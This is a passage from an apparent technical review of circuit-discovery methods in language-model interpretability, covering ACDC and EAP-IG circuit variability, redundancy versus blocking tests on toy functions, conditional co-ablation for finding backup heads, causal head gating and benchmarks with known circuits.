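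*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* applies this test to five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a word that followed the same five words earlier in the prompt. The researchers divided the words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a mixed condition. They ran ACDC on three separate samples of prompts for each model and condition, which gave 75 circuits.

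Much of the variation between circuits came from repeating the search, even though the circuits looked specialised. Depending on the model, the Jaccard index was 0.37 to 0.76 between circuits from different bands and only slightly higher, 0.39 to 0.79, between circuits from the same band.

To see whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions and added edges from one band's circuit. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on the other bands was 81 to 97 percent of the gain on that band. In all but the smallest model, the edges common to at least three conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the accuracy that was missing with only the edges common to all five.

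Repeated searches within one band led to the same conclusion. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 percent of edges appeared in all three circuits for a band, yet each circuit worked about equally well on the prompts used to find the others. The circuits for these tasks therefore seem to differ mainly in which interchangeable parts they include. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave a similar result.

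To check whether the tests could detect different mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers on a task where a cue determined whether to copy an answer from the prompt or recall a memorised one. Ablations had already confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. In these models, the same procedure as before found circuits that differed in both structure and function.

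However, the circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1 percent accuracy on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands reached only 71.7 percent on rarer words. The researchers attribute this to size, since the rare-word circuits had more edges. In the agreement experiment, those circuits were not consistently larger, and the difference was reversed in four of the five models.

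These circuits also show how little the removal test can reveal. All 75 passed, even though each left out edges that could have replaced some of its own. Removing any one circuit reduced accuracy to 0.44 percent or less, probably because removing the edges they shared was enough to break the task.

Other differences between circuits do reflect different mechanisms, as with the two agreement templates that Wu and colleagues compared, whose circuits were not interchangeable.

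#### Variation between examples and tasks

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits for single prompts. They used EAP-IG and RelP to score components in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the top 10 percent of components. They defined the task's circuit as the components kept for at least half of the prompts.

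The results depended on component size. The specificity gap in the table is the drop in accuracy from removing a task's own circuit minus the average drop from removing another task's circuit. Both rows are for EAP-IG.

| Components | Median share of a prompt's circuit that is also in the task's circuit | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

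Circuits of heads and blocks were stable from prompt to prompt, but removing one task's circuit hurt performance on other tasks about as much as on its own. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. So a component can score high and hurt performance when ablated, and we can still learn little from it about how the model does a particular task.

Neuron circuits were much more specific, but few neurons recurred across prompts. Li and Subramani did not test whether the neurons found for one prompt could replace those found for another, so these neurons could be interchangeable or respond to real differences between prompts.

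IOI was an exception. Removing its neuron circuit did not change accuracy on the task at all, so these high-scoring neurons were not needed even as a group, at least as measured by accuracy.

The choice of method affected which components were in the circuit more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and blocks for the same task had a Jaccard index of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. So a component's absence from one method's circuit is weak evidence that it isn't involved in the task.

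### Which purpose calls for which circuit?

A smallest faithful circuit is enough for a short explanation of how the network can produce the answer. It needs only one member of each redundant group, so a researcher can leave out a disputed component if another member of its group stays. The researcher should present the circuit as one way to produce the answer, since another search may find a different circuit.

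A full account of the mechanism has to include both members of a redundant pair, backups, and components that work against the answer. Integrated gradients along a joint path is more useful than single ablation for finding candidates, but it can miss dormant backups and flag path artefacts. The minimality criterion of Wang and colleagues can exclude the artefacts if the researcher sets a threshold well above the effect of random components.

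To predict how a network behaves when damaged, a circuit must respond to removals as the network does. Someone who plans to prune ten particular heads can limit the completeness test to sets K drawn from those ten, which is far more practical than testing every subset. The circuit must also record how its components combine, as well as which ones it contains. For example, the complete circuit is {x1, x2} for both x1·x2 and min(1, x1 + x2), but losing x1 destroys the first result and leaves the second unchanged.

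## How can one tell which case a component falls into?

A component with a high integrated-gradients (IG) score and no single ablation effect may be redundant, blocked or a path artefact. It may also help on some prompts and hurt on others, or the researcher may have compared two scores that measure different things. Six tests, in this order, separate most of these cases:

1. Give both methods the same baseline, prompts and metric.
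2. Compute IG along the component's own path.
3. Look at the ablation effects prompt by prompt, with their signs.
4. Ablate the component jointly with candidate partners.
5. Ablate it after removing the partners.
6. Repeat the ablations with matched random sets, on prompts that played no part in choosing the partners.

### Is the disagreement real?

The first step is to match the two methods, because a mismatch alone can produce a high IG score and an ablation effect of zero. If the disagreement disappears after matching, the methods never really disagreed about the component. The choice of replacement value can even reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods, so *CircuitKIT* reports several checks of a circuit instead of a single number.

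The shared metric must also be sensitive enough to show a component's effect. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) used the loss on the final answer to rank attention heads in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Since the reasoning usually states the answer, the models could copy it, and their loss on the final answer was below 0.004. Removing a head could therefore look harmless by this metric even if the reasoning depended on it. When Mishra pruned heads by this ranking, two 1.5-billion-parameter models lost 28 and 32 percentage points more accuracy than when the ranking used the loss on the reasoning.

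Own-path IG must equal the single ablation effect. If the two differ, either the integral has too few steps or the IG and ablation code change different things. If both are near zero while the joint-path score stays high, that score depends on moving other components too.

The gradients at each step of the joint path give a first clue. In min(1, x1 + x2) and x1(1 − x2), the gradient with respect to x1 is largest near the baseline. In x1·x2(1 − x2), it is zero at both ends of the path and peaks in the middle. A score that comes only from the middle of the path therefore suggests an artefact but does not prove one.

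Ablation effects on individual prompts show whether an average of zero is the result of cancellation. Large effects of both signs suggest that it is, especially if the same kind of prompt, such as those with plural subjects, has effects of the same sign in a second sample. Consistently negative effects mean that the component works against the answer. If the effects are close to zero on nearly every prompt, neither explanation holds, and the remaining tests have to involve other components.

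### Separating redundancy from blocking

The table shows the test results for the three toy functions. Both components have the value 1 in the intact network and 0 after removal, and a positive effect means the metric falls.

| Test | min(1, x1 + x2) | x1(1 − x2) | x1·x2(1 − x2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG score of x1, joint path | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| IG score of x1, own path | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Removing x1 alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
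| Removing x2 alone | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Removing x1 after x2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Removing both | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Conditional ablation alone cannot separate redundancy from blocking, because removing x1 after x2 has an effect of 1 in both cases. Joint ablation can, because its effect is 1 for the redundant pair and 0 for the blocked component. The reason is a simple sum:

```
removing both  =  removing x2 alone  +  removing x1 after x2

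redundant:   1 =  0 + 1
blocked:     0 = −1 + 1
artefact:    0 =  0 + 0
```

Removing a redundant partner does nothing by itself, whereas removing a blocker raises the metric first.

Summarising the relation between two components in one number loses this distinction. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) define the interaction of two edges as their joint effect minus the sum of their single effects. This equals 1 for both the redundant pair (1 − 0 − 0) and the blocked component (0 − 0 − (−1)), so a researcher should report the single and joint effects separately.

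Tan and colleagues also derive an estimate of the interaction for two edges that feed the same component. With effects measured as drops in the metric, it is

```
interaction ≈ −Δm₁ᵀ Q Δm₂
```

Here Δm₁ and Δm₂ are the changes that ablation makes to the two signals, and Q is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric in the intact network. Using this estimate would avoid running the joint ablation, but Tan and colleagues derive it only for small changes and smooth functions. For the three toy functions it gives 0, 1 and 1, while the true interactions are 1, 1 and 0. It misses the redundant pair because the metric is flat around the intact state, and it gives a nonzero interaction for the artefact because the metric is curved there. The estimate may help identify possible partners, but it can't replace the joint ablation.

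If every effect in the table is near zero, the researcher has ruled out redundancy and blocking only for the partners they tried. In min(1, x1 + x2 + x3), for example, removing any two of the three components changes nothing, so x1 would look like an artefact if the researcher tested it with only one partner at a time.

For a redundant pair, a further ablation shows whether the partner is a dormant backup. The researcher removes the main component and holds the partner at its output from the intact network. If the partner is a dormant backup, the metric falls, because the partner has to change its output to help. In min(1, x1 + x2), x2 is already 1, so the output stays at 1 when x1 is removed and x2 is held fixed.

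#### Why random sets and new prompts matter

GPT-2 small has 143 possible partners for each attention head, so a few will seem to interact with it by chance. Measuring the effects again on new prompts rules out most of these false partners. Removing random sets of heads shows how much of an effect comes from removing several heads at once. Removing the name-movers and their backups together does nearly twice as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. For random sets of the same size, Gong and colleagues found that the damage about equals the sum, so the extra damage is specific to the name-movers and their backups.

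### Finding partners by conditional co-ablation

The method that Gong and colleagues call conditional co-ablation searches for partners systematically. The researcher supplies a primary set S, such as the name-movers, and the method ranks all the other heads by how much their ablation effects grow once S is gone:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Remove each candidate head u alone and measure how much the logits change.
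3. Remove all of S together and record the new logits.
4. With S still removed, remove each candidate as well and measure the change again.
5. Subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4, and rank the candidates from the largest difference down.

With z_A for the logits after removing the set A, the score is

```
score of u = E(z_S − z_{S and u}) − E(z_none − z_u)

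E(v) = average over prompts of Σ p_w (v_w − v̄)²,   where v̄ = Σ p_w v_w
```

The sums run over all words w in the vocabulary, and p_w is the probability that the intact model gives to w. E is thus the variance of the logit changes, weighted by p_w. If two words each have a probability of 1/2 and an ablation raises one logit by 1 and lowers the other by 1, E is 1. If it raises both by 1, E is 0, because the model's predictions stay the same.

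Scoring the 141 candidates on the indirect object identification (IOI) task takes 284 forward runs per prompt and no gradients. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, scoring with 48 prompts took six minutes on one GPU.

#### How well it finds the IOI backups

Gong and colleagues tested whether the method could find the eight known backup heads when S consisted of the three name-mover heads. AUC is the area under the ROC curve for distinguishing backup heads from other heads, so chance gives 0.5.

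| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG with a zero baseline | 0.581 |
| Single ablation effect | 0.603 |
| Ablation effect after removing the name-movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Conditional co-ablation with matched wrong heads as S | 0.40 |

For the last row, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name-movers in depth and in how much their removal hurt the task and moved the logits. On new prompts, these sets did no better than chance, so the method finds the backups because the name-movers in particular are missing, not because the model is damaged.

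Gradients work nearly as well if one also compares the model before and after removing the name-movers. Gong and colleagues scored heads by gradient times activation in both states, and the difference between the two scores had an AUC of 0.911. A refined version reached 0.938. So the low AUCs of EAP-IG and single ablation seem to come from testing heads only in the intact model, and the choice between gradients and ablation seems to matter much less.

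The AUC of 0.941 makes the method look more precise than it is, because only four of its eight highest-ranked heads were known backups. The test may also be circular, because Wang and colleagues originally found the backups by removing the name-movers. Gong and colleagues therefore used the intact model alone to define a second set of five backups, based on what the heads attend to, what they copy and how little they contribute. Conditional co-ablation had an AUC of 0.983 for this set, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

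On this task, ranking heads by how strongly their activity correlated with that of the name-movers came close without any ablation, with an AUC of 0.93 for the original eight backups. Correlation is therefore a reasonable first filter for candidate partners, but heads can be active together without being able to replace each other.

#### Does it complete the circuit?

Gong and colleagues also measured incompleteness, which here means the difference between how much the full model and a circuit each lose when the name-movers are removed. Adding the eight highest-ranked heads to a circuit without backups lowered incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding random heads resulted in 0.50. The circuit with the eight known backups had an incompleteness of 0.30.

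This is good evidence that the circuit was missing heads of this kind, but weaker evidence that the method chose the right ones. Incompleteness fell further, to 0.18, with heads ranked only by their effect after the removal, although few of the known backups were near the top of that ranking. In another test, Gong and colleagues removed the name-movers together with the eight chosen heads, and compared the model's margin with its margin after removing the known backups instead of those eight. The two margins differed by 0.99 on average, only somewhat less than the 1.24 for random heads.

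The evidence is weaker outside IOI. In eleven of twelve tests with different primary sets and prompts, the scores correlated positively with how much each head actually repaired, but the average correlation across all twelve was only 0.12.

#### Which set should the researcher supply?

Conditional co-ablation cannot find the primary set. The set need not be complete, since the AUC was already 0.94 with a single name-mover. Wrong members do more harm than missing ones. Adding one unrelated head to the three name-movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74.

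A researcher with one disputed component could therefore supply that component as S. The toy functions give a further reason to do so. If E is simply the square of the change in the metric, the scores are:

| Supplied set | Candidate | min(1, x1 + x2) | x1(1 − x2) | x1·x2(1 − x2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x2 | x1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x1 | x2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Supplying the disputed component x1 separates all three cases. Removing a redundant component makes its partner more important, while removing a blocked component leaves its blocker with nothing to block. Supplying the partner x2 instead has the same weakness as conditional ablation, because x1 gets the same score whether it is redundant or blocked.

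A positive score still doesn't show that the partner helps, since E doesn't capture the direction of the change. To tell whether the partner helps, one has to measure its effect on the task metric.

### Sorting heads with learned gates

An alternative is to learn the roles of all the heads at once. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). They leave the model's weights alone and adjust only the gates, so as to make the right text as probable as possible:

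```
loss = −Σ log P(right text | prompt, gates) − λ Σ logit(gate)
```

The logit of a gate rises as the gate opens. A positive λ therefore adds a slight pressure to open the gates, and a negative λ a slight pressure to close them. Nam and colleagues fit the gates once with each sign, starting from the same solution, and read off each head's role:

| Role | Gate under pressure to open | Gate under pressure to close |
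|---|---|---|
| Helping | Open | Open |
| Interfering | Closed | Closed |
| Irrelevant | Open | Closed |

The gates of irrelevant heads follow the pressure because nothing else depends on them. As a check, Nam and colleagues took four Llama 3 models and switched off heads in order of their scores. Removing helping heads made the right text less probable, removing interfering heads made it more probable, and removing irrelevant heads changed little. The other fitted gates were still in place, so the test shows less about each head's role in the intact model.

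The toy functions show why that difference matters for disputed components if the metric takes the place of the log probability. In x1(1 − x2), fitting closes the gate of x2, which raises the metric to 1 and makes x1 necessary. The blocked component x1 therefore counts as helping, although it does nothing in the intact network. In x1·x2(1 − x2), a half-open gate for x2 raises the metric to 1/4, so even the path artefact counts as helping.

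In min(1, x1 + x2), pressure to close the gates can close either gate as long as the other stays open, so the same component may count as helping in one run and irrelevant in the next. Nam and colleagues found a lot of this variation across ten runs per model and task. On syntax questions, 67.9 percent of the heads in Llama-3.2-3B counted as helping in at least one run, but only 1.5 percent did in all ten. On mathematics, the figures were 75.1 and 24.6 percent.

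Nam and colleagues attribute these changes in role between runs to overlapping sets of heads that can each do the task. Noise in the fitting would also produce them, because every head has ten chances to pass the threshold. A role that changes from run to run is therefore a reason to test a head jointly with others, but not yet evidence that it is redundant.

### Trying the methods on known circuits

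In an ordinary trained model, nobody knows in advance which components matter for a task. Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real transformer. Researchers therefore build networks whose circuits they know. One way is to compile a program with Tracr, but most of the resulting weights are zero, unlike those of a trained model.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained more realistic networks to follow such programs. During training, they repeatedly swapped a component's activation for its value on another input. The network had to respond as the program would if the component belonged to the intended circuit, and keep the same output otherwise. By this swapping test, a component outside the circuit with a high IG score is a false positive.

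On 16 of these networks, EAP with integrated gradients found the circuits about as well as ACDC. The difference was not statistically significant, but 16 networks are too few to show that the two methods are equally good. EAP with a single gradient did poorly, perhaps because the gradients in these networks were very small.

The result was different for the IOI network with a known circuit in the *MIB* benchmark. Mueller and colleagues report that the version of EAP-IG that interpolates activations had an AUROC of 0.81, the best of all the methods they tried. The version that interpolates inputs scored 0.71, slightly below the 0.73 for a single gradient. IG's advantage over a single gradient therefore depends on the version and the network.

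Known circuits have limits as a test of disputed components:

- **The labels don't distinguish the cases.** They record only whether a component is inside the circuit, so they can reveal false positives but not whether a method can tell a redundant component from a blocked one.
- **Redundant pairs could escape the training.** The penalty that Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues describe applies to swapping one outside component. Two outside components that can replace each other might avoid it.
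- **The replacement value still matters.** Under mean ablation, only components inside the circuits had an effect. Under zero ablation, some outside them did too.
- **The networks are small and often alike.** Each performs a single task, and Tan and colleagues excluded 48 of them because their circuits duplicated those of eight others.

### Too many sets, and effects too small to measure

Researchers can't test a disputed component with every possible set of partners. One head in GPT-2 small has 143 single partners, 10,153 pairs and about 10⁴³ possible sets in all. Conditional co-ablation avoids this search by removing the whole primary set at once, which also captures any interactions among three or more heads. On IOI, summing only the pairwise interactions gave an AUC of 0.927, so most of the information was in the pairs. But the method still requires a guess if researchers don't know which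 set to remove.

Single neurons raise a different problem, because their effects can be too small to measure. Mishra removed neurons from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, which has about 250,000 of them, and measured the loss on the reasoning text. The median effect of one neuron was 0.000024, while changes no larger than rounding errors already moved the loss by about 0.0001. Mishra also ranked the neurons separately on two halves of the data and compared the rankings:

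| Neurons removed together | Rank correlation between the two halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

For single neurons, the results from the two halves hardly agreed. A single ablation effect of zero would therefore be almost no evidence about whether one of these neurons matters, and a disagreement with IG could be due entirely to noise. The ranking was fairly reproducible for groups of 100.

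Mishra concludes that the effects of single neurons cancel, because removing a group of 100 neurons raised the loss in 45 of 50 cases, while the sum of their separate effects was negative in all 50. This is weak evidence, because if the separate effects are smaller than the rounding error, a slight measurement bias could make every sum negative. The result also comes from one family of models run at 16-bit precision, so the size at which effects become measurable may differ with other models or precisions.

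Attention heads are much larger than neurons, and their effects are often measurable one at a time. For neurons, a researcher can start by measuring groups and divide a group further only while its effect stays reproducible on new prompts. However, a group's effect doesn't show which of its members IG flagged correctly.
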